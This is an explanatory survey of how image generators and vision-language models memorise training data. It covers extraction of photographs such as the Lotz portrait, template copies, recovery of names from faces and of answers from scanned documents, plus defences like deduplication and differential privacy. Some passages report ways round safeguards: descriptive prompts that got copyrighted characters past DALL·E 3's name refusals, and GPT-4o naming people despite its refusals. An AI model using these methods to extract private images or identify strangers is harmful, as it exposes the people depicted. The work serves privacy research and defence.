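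A label or caption doesn't have to describe a picture to help a model memorise it. Gu and colleagues trained a generator on the 50,000 small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, and found no copies among its outputs. When they gave the pictures random labels and trained again, more than 65% of the outputs were copies. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in matching models. They shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 image-caption pairs they were measuring, and the shuffled pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, against 0.440 for the rest. The generic or wrong alt text common in web data may therefore increase memorisation as well as making the model less accurate.

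Larger models can store more training images, although the size of the effect varies. Gu and colleagues measured the largest dataset at which at least 90% of an image generator's outputs were copies. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised that size from about 1,000 pictures to about 5,000. Making it deeper increased memorisation only up to a point, after which memorisation fell. For models that match images with text, Wang and colleagues found only a small difference, with an average memorisation score of 0.438 for a standard model and 0.457 for a larger one.

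A model also memorises more if it trains longer on the same data, but the effect depends on the amount of data. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of celebrities. Picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying started much later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph in the dataset, so about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. Wider networks started copying sooner. Copying never started when there were enough photographs for the size of the network.

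Larger datasets still delayed copying when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, so that every model had seen each picture equally often. They conclude that the underlying cause isn't that models see each picture less often in a larger dataset. The network first learns the broad patterns that pictures share, and it takes longer to learn the fine detail that distinguishes one training picture from another, especially when there are many pictures. This is compatible with the evidence on duplicates, because a picture with 100 copies gets 100 times as much training as an unduplicated picture in the same dataset, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues repeated every picture equally.

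Matching models show a weaker version of the same effect. When Jayaraman and colleagues cut training on 10 million pairs from 200 passes to 20, their measure of memorisation fell from 9.2 to 5.8 points. Even a single pass does not guarantee against memorisation, since Wang and colleagues found that badly captioned and unusual pairs still scored highest when a model saw every pair only once.

### Rare pictures and Feldman's argument

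Some memorisation may be necessary, as Vitaly Feldman argued for classification models in the 2020 paper *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Real data has a *long tail*, meaning that many kinds of thing each appear only once or twice. Suppose a dataset contains a single, correctly labelled photograph of an okapi, a relative of the giraffe. A model can't tell whether this is a useful example of a rare animal or a mislabelled zebra. If it ignores every such example, it will fail on all the rare kinds, which together can make up a substantial part of the data it later has to classify. To be as accurate as possible, it has to fit the single examples, including some that are mislabelled.

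Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. They ranked training pairs by memorisation score, removed the top ones and trained a new model. Removing up to about 100 pairs made the model more accurate. Removing memorised pairs was at first better than removing the same number at random, but became worse somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs. Their explanation is that the most memorised pairs are mostly captioning mistakes, which only do harm, and the next ones are mostly unusual but correct examples, which help the model with rare subjects.

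Feldman's argument, however, is about labels. A classifier has to learn that a photograph shows an okapi, but it doesn't have to store enough detail to reproduce the photograph. The argument also depends on the rare example being useful for later cases, as when a photograph of one okapi helps a classifier recognise others. One person's social security number doesn't help a model predict anyone else's. The argument is therefore a reason to expect that reducing memorisation will lower accuracy somewhat on rare subjects, but not a reason to think that an image generator has to store private documents.

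### Preventing memorisation during training

One precaution is to remove duplicate images before training. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports that a generator retrained on deduplicated CIFAR-10 memorised fewer images, but the drop was not substantial. According to the paper, the effect would probably be larger for Stable Diffusion, where duplication and extraction were more closely linked.

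Stable Diffusion v2.1 rarely makes exact copies of training pictures, and many researchers credit the removal of duplicates. Kim and No instead think the main reason is its new text encoder, which no longer pads prompts with the end marker. Comparing v2.1 with the earlier version can't settle the question because so many things changed at once. Neither change stopped v2.1 from often reproducing a training picture's layout with different colours or textures. In the lists of 500 test prompts that Kim and colleagues used for each version, exact copies of the training picture paired with the prompt fell from 86 to 4, but these partial copies fell only from 229 to 215.

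Developers can also vary the captions so that the model is less likely to tie a picture to one particular caption. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes using software to write 20 captions for each picture and picking one at random each time the picture is used in training. Other methods add noise to the caption's embedding or replace some captions with random words. In Wang and colleagues' matching models, using five captions per picture reduced the average memorisation score only slightly, from 0.438 to 0.423, but raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.9%. Jayaraman and colleagues instead hid 30% of each caption's tokens at random, which cut their measure of memorisation from 9.2 to 3.8 points and lowered accuracy from 25.2% to 24.1%. Hiding half the tokens cut the measure to 1.9 points, but accuracy dropped to 20.3%. The 30% setting therefore reduces memorisation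 with little loss of accuracy, and developers don't need to know in advance which pictures are sensitive.

Bonnaire and colleagues' results suggest stopping training after quality has levelled off but before copying begins. This is hard with a web dataset because copying begins at different times for different pictures. The model may already have stored a picture that has hundreds of copies while it is still learning from the rest. According to *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, the usual warning sign, a growing gap between the loss on training pictures and the loss on unseen ones, is also unreliable for flow models.

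A more targeted approach is to monitor each pair during training and skip it once it shows signs of memorisation. One sign is an unusually low loss, although easy images such as a plain red circle also have a low loss. Another is a large difference between the noise estimates with and without the caption. According to Kim and colleagues' analysis, however, this difference becomes small again once both estimates reproduce the picture, so a fixed threshold could miss some of the worst cases.

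Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, propose *selective learning*, which keeps the picture but blocks one feature of it. Their example is the film character Kung Fu Panda. At each step the software calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the loss. It does this once for the caption "a panda doing Kung Fu" (*m*) and once for a description of the protected feature, such as the character's yellowish-brown shorts (*f*). It then removes from *m* the part that points in the same direction as *f*:

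new gradient = *m* − (⟨*m*, *f*⟩ / ‖*f*‖²) × *f*

With two parameters, if *m* is (3, 1) and *f* is (1, 0), the new gradient is (0, 1). The software then lengthens it to match the original gradient's length and updates the parameters. In a test with one picture of the character, the model reproduced the character's protected details after ordinary fine-tuning, but produced a generic panda doing kung fu after selective learning.

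The guarantee applies only to very small steps and only to the direction that the description specifies, so another description of the same character may give a different direction. Someone also has to write the description beforehand, which a film studio could do for its characters but nobody could do for the unknown people in 100,000 résumés.

*Differential privacy* is the one method here that gives a mathematical guarantee for every record without anyone having to identify the sensitive ones. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that *D*′ lacks one record. A training method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models:

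Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much a single record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 0.1 the probability can change by a factor of at most 1.11, at ε = 1 by 2.7, and at ε = 8 by nearly 3,000. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a photograph was in the training data. Ignoring δ, what they learn from the model could raise their estimate to at most 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. The guarantee alone therefore provides very little protection at ε = 8, although actual leakage may be much lower than these limits.

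The usual way to guarantee that no single image has much influence on a model is to cap how much each example can change the parameters at a step and then add random noise to the total. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz warn that a meaningful guarantee often takes so much noise that the model becomes significantly worse. Feldman's argument suggests that the loss would be greatest for rare subjects, because the noise would hide the signal from a single okapi photograph but not the combined signal from thousands of beach photographs. Social bias would also remain, because it is a pattern across many images.

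Differential privacy protects individual records, and a person may appear in many of them. For someone with *k* records, the limit rises from ε to *k* × ε. With ε = 1, ten photographs of a person could together change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is no real protection. The same applies to a photograph that appears at ten web addresses, so differential privacy works better after a developer has removed duplicates. A developer could instead treat all of a person's pictures as one record, but would then have to identify who is in every picture, probably by running face recognition on billions of photographs. That would itself be a serious intrusion on privacy.

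Only whoever trains the model can take these measures. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) points out that many developers now start from a model trained by someone else and had no control over that training. A company that builds a product on Stable Diffusion v1.4 can remove duplicates from its own fine-tuning data, but the Lotz portrait is already in the parameters it downloads.

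## Image generators that reproduce photographs and copyrighted works

For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, researchers recovered about a hundred training pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4, including the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz. They deliberately tested the pictures that the model was most likely to have memorised, so their numbers do not measure how often image generators copy.

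### How researchers extracted photographs from Stable Diffusion

The researchers expected the model to copy pictures that appeared many times in its training data. They used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among the 160 million training pictures and chose the 350,000 with the most copies. They then used each picture's caption as a prompt 500 times, generating 175 million pictures.

The model starts from different random noise each time, so the same caption normally gives different pictures. If at least 10 of the 500 pictures were almost identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised the picture. Comparing whole pictures produced false matches, such as two unrelated pictures with grey backgrounds, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and required every pair of corresponding tiles to match closely.

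They then compared the suspected copies with the training pictures, using the distance

*d* = √( Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / *n* )

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the values at the same position in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02, and the Lotz copy was 0.031 from the original. The researchers accepted anything up to 0.15, which gave 94 copies. They also looked through the top 1,000 candidates by eye and found 13 more copies that had missed the threshold. They give the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.

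Of the extracted pictures, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% showed logos or posters. Copyright notices restricted the use of 35% of the pictures. The best-known example, the portrait of Lotz, shows that a generator can reproduce a named person's photograph, but she is a public figure and the portrait was her Wikipedia profile picture, under a licence that allows reuse. The researchers published only pictures of public figures and don't say whether any of the unpublished ones showed private people.

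The model copied 109 different training pictures when prompted with 350,000 captions, a rate of 0.031%, or about one caption in 3,200. Dividing by the 175 million generated pictures instead would be wrong, because each copied training picture is counted only once, even though the model usually produced it many times.

This rate would probably be lower for captions chosen at random, because most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data and a typical picture has far fewer. When the researchers tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures, they extracted none.

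It is not an upper limit either. The researchers tried only about 0.2% of the training pictures, with one prompt for each. Their method would miss a picture that the model reproduced in only 5 of 500 attempts, and most copies of part of a picture. Other models can also be worse. The same researchers extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures (2.3%) from Imagen, a larger generator that Google had not released. Some of the difference probably comes from testing only the top 1,000 instead of the top 350,000. But they also extracted 3 of Imagen's 500 most unusual training pictures, each of which had appeared only once, so removing duplicates would not have protected those three.

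### Copies of part of a picture

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, looked for a broader kind of copying. They counted a generated picture as a copy if any object in it, or its background, looked the same as in a training picture, apart from small changes such as a flip or a shift in colour. They generated one picture for each of 9,000 random captions from Stable Diffusion's training data, then searched 12 million training pictures for matches. About 170 generated pictures (1.88%) scored above 0.5 on an automatic measure of copying, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying among them.

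That is about 60 times the rate in the extraction study, even though these captions were random and each had only one attempt. The rate is higher mainly because this study counts an image as a copy even if it reproduces only a single sofa from a shop's photograph. Somepalli and colleagues also searched less than 0.6% of the training data, so they must have missed copies. For example, the model reproduced Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the part they searched. However, captions from the training data may trigger copies more often than the prompts people normally write.

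None of the generated pictures matched the picture whose caption was used as the prompt, but certain phrases produced matches to pictures with other captions. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the results contained the same sofa, whatever picture hung above it.

Researchers call an output a *template copy* when the model reproduces a fixed part of a picture while the rest varies, and a *verbatim copy* when it reproduces nearly the whole picture. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, identified template copies by studying online shops' pictures, which often show the same furnished room with different carpets. The generator reproduces the room and changes the colour of the carpet. To detect these copies, Webster masked the part that varied and compared only the rest.

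Webster found the following numbers of copies in five generators:

| Generator | Duplicates removed before training? | Verbatim copies of the prompt's own picture | Verbatim copies of another picture | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
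| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

These counts can't be read as rates, because Webster tested Midjourney by hand on only about 100 prompts, chosen because they looked promising on Stable Diffusion v1. Between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, verbatim copies fell from 108 to 4, but template copies fell only from 45 to 21. Software that removes duplicates compares whole pictures, so it may keep a hundred photographs of one room that differ only in the carpet. Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion v1 that other developers fine-tuned to make more realistic pictures, still reproduced the original model's training pictures.

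The extraction study and Webster both used captions from the training data. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) showed that people can get template copies without such captions. They collected 108 phrases for products, such as "area rug" and "unisex T-shirt", from online shops and added simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue". For 43 of the 108 phrases, Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduced at least one template that the researchers could recognise. They found 67 templates in total.

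Some of the templates included people. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person who had modelled clothes for an online shop. This is arguably more worrying than the Lotz portrait, because someone who asks for a T-shirt without naming anyone would assume that the software had invented the face and might use it in an advertisement. That person presumably agreed to appear in the shop's pictures, but probably not in anyone else's.

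Yarkoni and colleagues also checked whether people write such prompts. Their phrases appeared in 12,706 of 7.13 million prompts from Midjourney users (0.18%) and in 818 of 1.8 million from Stable Diffusion users (0.05%). They ran 35 of the shortest on Stable Diffusion v1.4, and 15 produced template copies. These prompts are a small share of all use, but with millions of users, they could still produce many accidental copies.

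### How the copy-detection score works

Pixel distance is a poor measure of copying. When the extraction researchers tested small generators trained on CIFAR-10, nearly all the pairs within a distance of 0.05 were pictures of plain blue sky or green landscape, which look alike without being copies. A copy that the generator has shifted sideways or cropped can also be far from the original at every pixel.

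Most recent studies therefore use SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), which Meta researchers developed for content moderation, to recognise new uploads of pictures that moderators had already judged. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines two pictures as copies if both come from the same flat image, so two photographs of one sofa from different angles are not copies.

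SSCD is a neural network that turns a picture into a *descriptor*, typically a list of 512 numbers. Training uses two altered versions of each picture, made by cropping, blurring or recolouring it, or by adding text or emoji. Sometimes part of one picture is pasted into another so that the network learns to recognise partial copies. The loss resembles CLIP's, but it rewards the network for matching the two versions of a picture instead of matching a picture with its caption. A second part of the loss pushes each descriptor away from its nearest unrelated neighbour. This spreads the descriptors out, so that a given similarity score means roughly the same thing for different kinds of picture.

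The SSCD score of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their descriptors, so identical pictures score 1. CLIP uses the same calculation to compare a picture with a caption. Studies of memorisation usually count a score above 0.7 as a copy, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* uses this threshold to identify highly memorised pictures. The threshold is a convention, and Somepalli and colleagues used 0.5. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset cleaned with SSCD, reports that the developers of SSCD recommend 0.75, the level at which 90% of the pairs flagged in their test were real copies.

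That 90% may not hold for image generators. In the SSCD test, one picture in five was an altered copy of another. Suppose 10,000 generated pictures include only 10 copies, and the score catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 19 pictures, more than half of them false alarms. Researchers therefore need to look at the flagged pictures before reporting a rate.

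Some false alarms score very high. *MONET* includes pictures that scored 0.91 and 0.92 although their data and titles were completely different. The score also misses copies, particularly when the generator combines several sources. Yarkoni and colleagues found a generated picture with a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another, and note that standard measures miss such blends although a person can easily see where each part came from. They asked 70 volunteers to compare generated pictures with the suspected sources, and the answers generally supported the researchers' own judgements. A score above 0.7 is therefore good evidence of a verbatim copy once someone has looked at the pair, but a low score is only weak evidence that the generator copied nothing.

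### Copyrighted characters

A generated picture of Nintendo's Mario can score low on similarity to every picture in the training data and still obviously be Mario. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 popular characters from films, cartoons and games. The study used GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, to judge whether each character was recognisable, and found its judgements 82.5% accurate.

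Blocking names in prompts is not enough to stop an image generator from drawing copyrighted characters. Playground v2.5, an open-weight generator, produced about 60% of the characters tested when the prompt named them, and about 48% when the prompt described their appearance in about 60 words without the name. The much shorter prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman, but some descriptions still got through.

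To test which words worked best, the researchers also counted how often each word appeared with a character's name in LAION's captions and used the most frequent ones as prompts. A prompt of five of these words worked almost as well as the full description, and a prompt of 20 worked better. This suggests that the generator had learned which words go with which character from its training captions.

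A character is stored differently from a memorised photograph. To reproduce the Lotz portrait, the model needs the details of one picture, including its pose, lighting and background, and those details come out nearly the same each time. Mario appears in thousands of training pictures by different artists, in different poses and places. The model learns the cap, moustache and overalls that these pictures share in much the same way as it learns what a dog looks like, and can then draw him in a scene that no one has drawn. Because most video-game plumbers in the training data are probably Mario, he is also the most likely result when someone asks for a plumber from a video game.

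Deleting or blocking one source picture could therefore work for the Lotz portrait, but it won't work for Mario. A filter has to recognise him in any pose. The legal question also differs, because copyright can protect a character as well as particular pictures of it.

Famous paintings fall between the two. The training data may contain thousands of pictures of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, but they all show the same image. Somepalli and colleagues shortened a prompt for the painting step by step until only "painting" and "wave" remained, and Stable Diffusion still drew a wave shaped like Hokusai's. How much the pictures vary matters more here than how many there are. The model learns one image from thousands of copies, rather than a character, as it does from thousands of different pictures of Mario.

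The best-known examples of copied characters come from the lawsuit that Disney and Universal filed against Midjourney in June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) sets Midjourney's pictures beside the studios' own pictures of the same characters. Most of the prompts named the character, such as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" and "Bart Simpson riding a skateboard". Others named only a title or a studio. "Guardians of the Galaxy, 2023, 4K" produced Groot, Drax and Rocket, and the single word "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* The law firm Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* describes another example from the complaint, in which "Superhero fight scene" produced a copyrighted character that the prompt didn't name.

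The studios chose these examples to win a case, so they show what Midjourney can produce but not how often it does so. The studios also allege that Midjourney "accessed the data" it stores about their works. The pictures can't prove this, since a model that had learned what Yoda looks like would produce them without looking up stored data. Midjourney's main defence is fair use, and the case was still going on in July 2026 (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*).

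### Generators released in 2025 and 2026

Recent generators still draw characters readily. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (March 2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana. They used 1,809 prompts for 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. For most generators, 30% to 45% of prompts produced a recognisable character, celebrity or logo. When the prompt described the subject without naming it, the average was still 27% to 28%.

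All 11 hosted generators refused some prompts, from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2, while the three open-weight ones refused none. Logos appeared most often and celebrities least. The actor Daniel Craig was recognisable in 19 of 56 attempts across the 14 generators, compared with 40 of 56 for Wonder Woman.

These percentages are rough because they come from an image-reading model that was right only 67.7% of the time when the researchers tested it on pictures labelled by people. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 86% of the pictures that showed the intended subject, but also nearly half of those that didn't. Some of the wrongly flagged pictures may have shown a different character or logo, in which case the model was more accurate than its scores suggest. Even so, a difference of a few percentage points between two generators means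 little. The researchers work for Sony, which owns many characters and has an interest in the result, although they tested their own prompts on every generator in the same way.

GPT Image 1 and Nano Banana are the most relevant to chat services, since ChatGPT and Gemini offer image generation based on them. However, Hoag and colleagues used the versions that OpenAI and Google sell to software developers, and the chat services may rewrite or block prompts differently. The study also tested only for recognisable subjects, so its results don't show whether these generators reproduce particular photographs.

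Image generators probably copy photographs less often than they used to. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that verbatim copies are much less common in models trained on data without duplicates, which agrees with Webster's counts. Yarkoni and colleagues also tried their prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, all released in 2024. They still got some template copies, but fewer than from older models, and they were usually less exact. An ordinary prompt to a current generator is probably very unlikely to produce a near-exact copy of a photograph.

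It is harder to say how much rarer copying has become, because Yarkoni and colleagues mainly reused phrases that had made Stable Diffusion v1.4 copy its training images. A model with different training data may have memorised different pictures and respond to different phrases, so this test would underestimate its copying. Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced one picture of a beach towel, but it still drew a person in the same pose as in the original.

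Researchers have also searched newer models much less thoroughly. In *Steering Away from Memorization*, Karnik, Kim and colleagues (2026) still relied mainly on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.1. So few memorised pictures had been confirmed for the later Stable Diffusion XL that they fine-tuned the model to memorise some. The later model may memorise less, or researchers may not have searched it enough. Repeating the extraction study's 175 million attempts on a hosted generator would cost $1.75 million even at one cent per picture.

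Some newer generators are *autoregressive*. They make a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes one token after another, instead of removing noise from the whole picture as diffusion models do. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports extracting 698 training pictures from one such model, VAR-d30, which shows that memorisation isn't limited to diffusion models. The researchers gave the model the beginning of each picture and had it complete the rest. Because this method requires part of the picture already, it is a smaller risk to privacy than getting a photograph from a name.

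The main obstacle is that most leading developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can only test pictures they already suspect are in it. *GenAI Confessions* (2025), for example, uses ten pictures that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised, together with their captions from LAION-5B. A near-exact copy of a distinctive photograph is convincing evidence of memorisation even without access to the training data. But if a closed generator repeatedly produces the same unfamiliar face, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it belongs to a real person.

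The developers could check this themselves, since they have both the model and the training data. They could generate images from a random sample of training captions, search the whole training set for matches and publish the match rate, including template copies. No such figure seems to be public for GPT Image 1, Nano Banana or later generators.

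## Names, documents and films recovered from models that read images

A matching model such as CLIP outputs only scores, but the scores can reveal which name it associates with a face. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) used this to test whether a model had trained on captioned pictures of a particular person. They scored up to 30 photographs of an actor against 1,000 names, placing each name in 21 phrases such as "a photo of [name]". For each phrase, they found the highest-scoring name for every photograph and kept the most frequent one. If that was the actor's real name for at least one phrase, they concluded that the actor was in the training data.

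They first tried this on CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of 400 million pairs. The test detected at least 69% of 144 people who each appeared in the dataset fewer than 300 times. It wrongly flagged none of the eight people the researchers had found who weren't in the dataset, but with so few people, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 30%.

Better evidence comes from a more controlled experiment, in which researchers trained CLIP models on 2.8 million image-caption pairs, adding captioned pictures of 100 actors and leaving out 100 others. When each actor had 75 pictures, the test detected more than 95% of the included actors and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others. With ten pictures it detected about two-thirds, and with one picture about a quarter. One captioned picture is therefore sometimes enough to detect a person in a dataset this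 small, though one picture among billions is probably much harder to detect.

### From a photograph to a name

This test only works for someone who already knows the name. Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, started with only the photographs and tried to recover the names. They used about 8,000 people from VGGFace2, a public collection of labelled face photographs, and mixed their names with about a million names of living people from Wikipedia. The long list makes the task harder but a correct answer more convincing. If a short list contained only one Korean name, a model could pick it for a Korean actor without having learned that actor's face.

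About 1,000 of the 8,000 people were not in the training data, so Webster and Furon could measure the original test's false positives as well as its detections. With its original settings, the test detected between 45% and 55% of the people in the data and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. This is worse than the first results but far better than guessing.

To recover an unknown name, the researchers scored each photograph of the person against every name on the list and counted how often each name came first. They accepted the name that came first most often only if it was far enough ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise gave no answer. The relevant measure is *precision*, the share of the answers given that are correct. Requiring a larger lead gives fewer answers but higher precision.

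At 99.5% precision, or one wrong name in 200, the most exposed model revealed about a third of the names. It was a large CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The other six models revealed between 0.7% and 23%. The true differences are probably smaller, because 400 answers can include only two mistakes at this precision, so one or two mislabelled test photographs could change a model's result a lot. At 95% precision, the seven models' results were much closer together, ranging from 25% to 47%.

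These results were based on an average of several hundred photographs per person, which few people would have of a stranger. With ten photographs per person, the most exposed model still revealed 19% of the names at 99.5% precision and 42% at 95%.

Image-reading models can name people in photographs without being given a list of names to choose from. Webster and Furon gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one photograph of each of 4,000 people and collected about ten guesses per person. The guesses included the right name for 52.5% of the people. The figure was 33.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.4% for Pixtral 12B, a smaller open-weight model. GPT-4o and Gemini normally refuse to name people in photographs, but the refusals did not prevent these identifications.

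Ten guesses are of limited use to someone who can't tell which one is right, so Webster and Furon used a CLIP model to score GPT-4o's guesses alongside 10,000 other names and kept only those that clearly scored highest. At 95% precision, this correctly identified 22% of the people. That is a better estimate of how many people someone could identify with reasonable confidence than 52.5%, which is the share whose names GPT-4o could produce at all.

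The results can't be applied directly to private people or to current models, because the people in VGGFace2 are public figures and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. The test photographs also came from the web, so some may have been in the training data. A model may sometimes have recalled a particular caption instead of recognising the face, as with the photograph of David Beckham.

A name can also lead to further information. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave more than 50 models invented profiles that linked names and faces to sensitive details. They found that 60% of widely used models could piece together information about an individual, with up to 80% accuracy, through inference rather than recall of training data.

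### Models trained on blurred faces

Webster and Furon used the same method to check whether blurring faces before training protects people. They compared two CLIP models trained on DataComp pictures with blurred faces against the most exposed LAION model, which was trained on unblurred faces. The table gives the share of names recovered at 95% precision.

| Model | Ordinary photograph | Tight crop of the face | Face heavily blurred |
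|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, blurred training faces | 36% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Smaller model, blurred training faces | 6% | 6% | 0.5% |
| LAION model, unblurred training faces | 45% | 26% | 0.03% |

Blurring did not stop the larger model from linking names to photographs, partly because the photographs show more than the face. VGGFace2 photographs include the whole head and a little of the background, so a hairstyle, a team shirt or a stage microphone can help. When Webster and Furon cropped the photographs tightly to the face, the share of names the larger model recovered fell from 36% to 2%. The LAION model also did worse on tight crops but still recovered 26% of the names, so cropping alone can't explain such a large drop in the larger model's results.

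The surroundings were not enough by themselves either. When the researchers heavily blurred the face and left everything else visible, the larger model recovered almost no names, so it had probably learned combinations of facial and other features. Webster and Furon conclude that the blur in the training pictures was too weak, which would have left the colouring and rough shape of each face. The face detector may also have missed some faces and left them unblurred. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

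It also doesn't measure how well stronger blurring would protect people, because the heavy blur was on the test photographs, and someone trying to identify a stranger would use a clear photograph. A developer would have to train a new model on heavily blurred faces to find out. Stronger blurring in the training data would probably protect people better, since the model couldn't learn their faces, but the captions would still contain names that the model could link to clothes or places.

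The exact numbers are uncertain. The smaller model's results for ordinary and cropped photographs are identical to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. The larger model's 36% is also higher than the 25% that Webster and Furon report for it at the same precision in their main results. The difference between ordinary and cropped photographs is too large for either problem to explain.

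### Answers missing from the page

An image-reading model can also reveal details from its training data that aren't visible in the user's picture. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) tested this on three models that answer questions about scanned letters, reports, tickets and other documents. They took documents from the training data, blanked out the answer to a question, and asked the original question. A model that still answered correctly had either memorised the answer or worked it out from the rest of the page.

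To tell these apart, the researchers trained a second version of each model without the 4,654 questions they were testing. They counted an answer as memorised only if the first version gave it and the second did not. By this measure, Donut, a document-reading model, memorised 63 answers (1.4%) when trained on the highest-resolution scans and 756 (16%) when trained on the lowest-resolution ones. A model can't read small print in a low-resolution scan, so memorising the answer is often the only way to reduce the loss. The same thing happens when a model that matches pictures to captions trains on a picture with the wrong caption.

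Some memorised answers were names of individuals, travel destinations or ticket serial numbers, and some appeared only once in the training data. To check further for memorisation, Pinto and colleagues trained many more versions, including each question in the training data for 25 and leaving it out for 25. Most of the answers they had counted as memorised came only from versions trained on them. PaLI-3, the largest of the three models, had first been trained on web data and memorised far less. At its highest resolution, it produced no personal details.

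The wording of the question mattered more than the document. Removing all the text from the page reduced Donut's memorised answers from 63 to 26, and asking the question about an unrelated document reduced them to 4. When the researchers asked an unrelated question about the right document, Donut gave no memorised answers. Someone with a blank copy of a standard form could therefore recover some details by guessing the question, but probably fewer than in the main results.

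Pinto and colleagues also found a defence that slightly improved accuracy. They added copies of the training documents with the answers blanked out, and trained the models to reply that the answer was not present. They could then extract only 2 memorised answers from Donut and none from the other models. They warn that a better attack might still succeed, and that the stock reply could itself hint that a document was in the training data. They tested only the models' outputs, so the defence may suppress the answers without erasing them.

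### Details learned in passing

A model can learn a fact from text and give it in response to a picture, or the other way round. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, studied this with 100 invented people, each with a set of generated portraits and written descriptions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, to name the people. When trained only on descriptions, it named everyone from a new description and about 36% from a portrait. When trained only on portraits, it named everyone from a new portrait and about 64% from a description. Deleting someone's photographs from a dataset may therefore not stop a model from naming them in a picture, although real people are seldom described online in as much detail as these invented ones.

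The same researchers tested whether a model memorises private details that have nothing to do with its task. They printed a three-digit "favorite number" on each portrait as a stand-in for something like a social security number, which the model would refuse to discuss. The task was only to name the person, and learning the number didn't help with that. The researchers then compared the model's loss on a portrait with the right number to its loss on the same portrait with someone else's number.

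The researchers measured the result as an *AUC*, the probability that a test scores a random true case above a random false one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. After 100 passes through the data, the AUC had risen from about 50% to about 70%, so the model had kept some trace of the numbers. But the researchers almost never managed to extract the numbers directly.

At an AUC of 70%, a wrong number ranks above the right one about 30% of the time. Someone who tried all 1,000 possible numbers would, very roughly, find 300 wrong ones ranked above the right one, so the trace, though real, is by itself a poor way to learn the number.

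In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) found similar traces after a single pass through the training data. They printed invented user names on half of the pictures used to fine-tune two models. Direct questions revealed nothing, but simple classifiers trained on the models' internal values could tell user names from the training data apart from new ones. The researchers attribute this to processing only a few pictures at a time. In a small batch, a user name may happen to appear with a particular answer, and training then adjusts the parameters as if the name helped to predict that answer. However, the researchers used only five names in training, so each appeared on about a tenth of the pictures, far more often than a stranger's name from a web page would.

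Both experiments involved fine-tuning, which is also how a company might adapt an assistant to a user's photo album. *DP^2-VL* (2026) considers an attacker who collects someone's private photographs and fine-tunes a model to answer questions about that person. Cleaning the original training data would not prevent this attack, because the attacker supplies the photographs.

### Films from single frames

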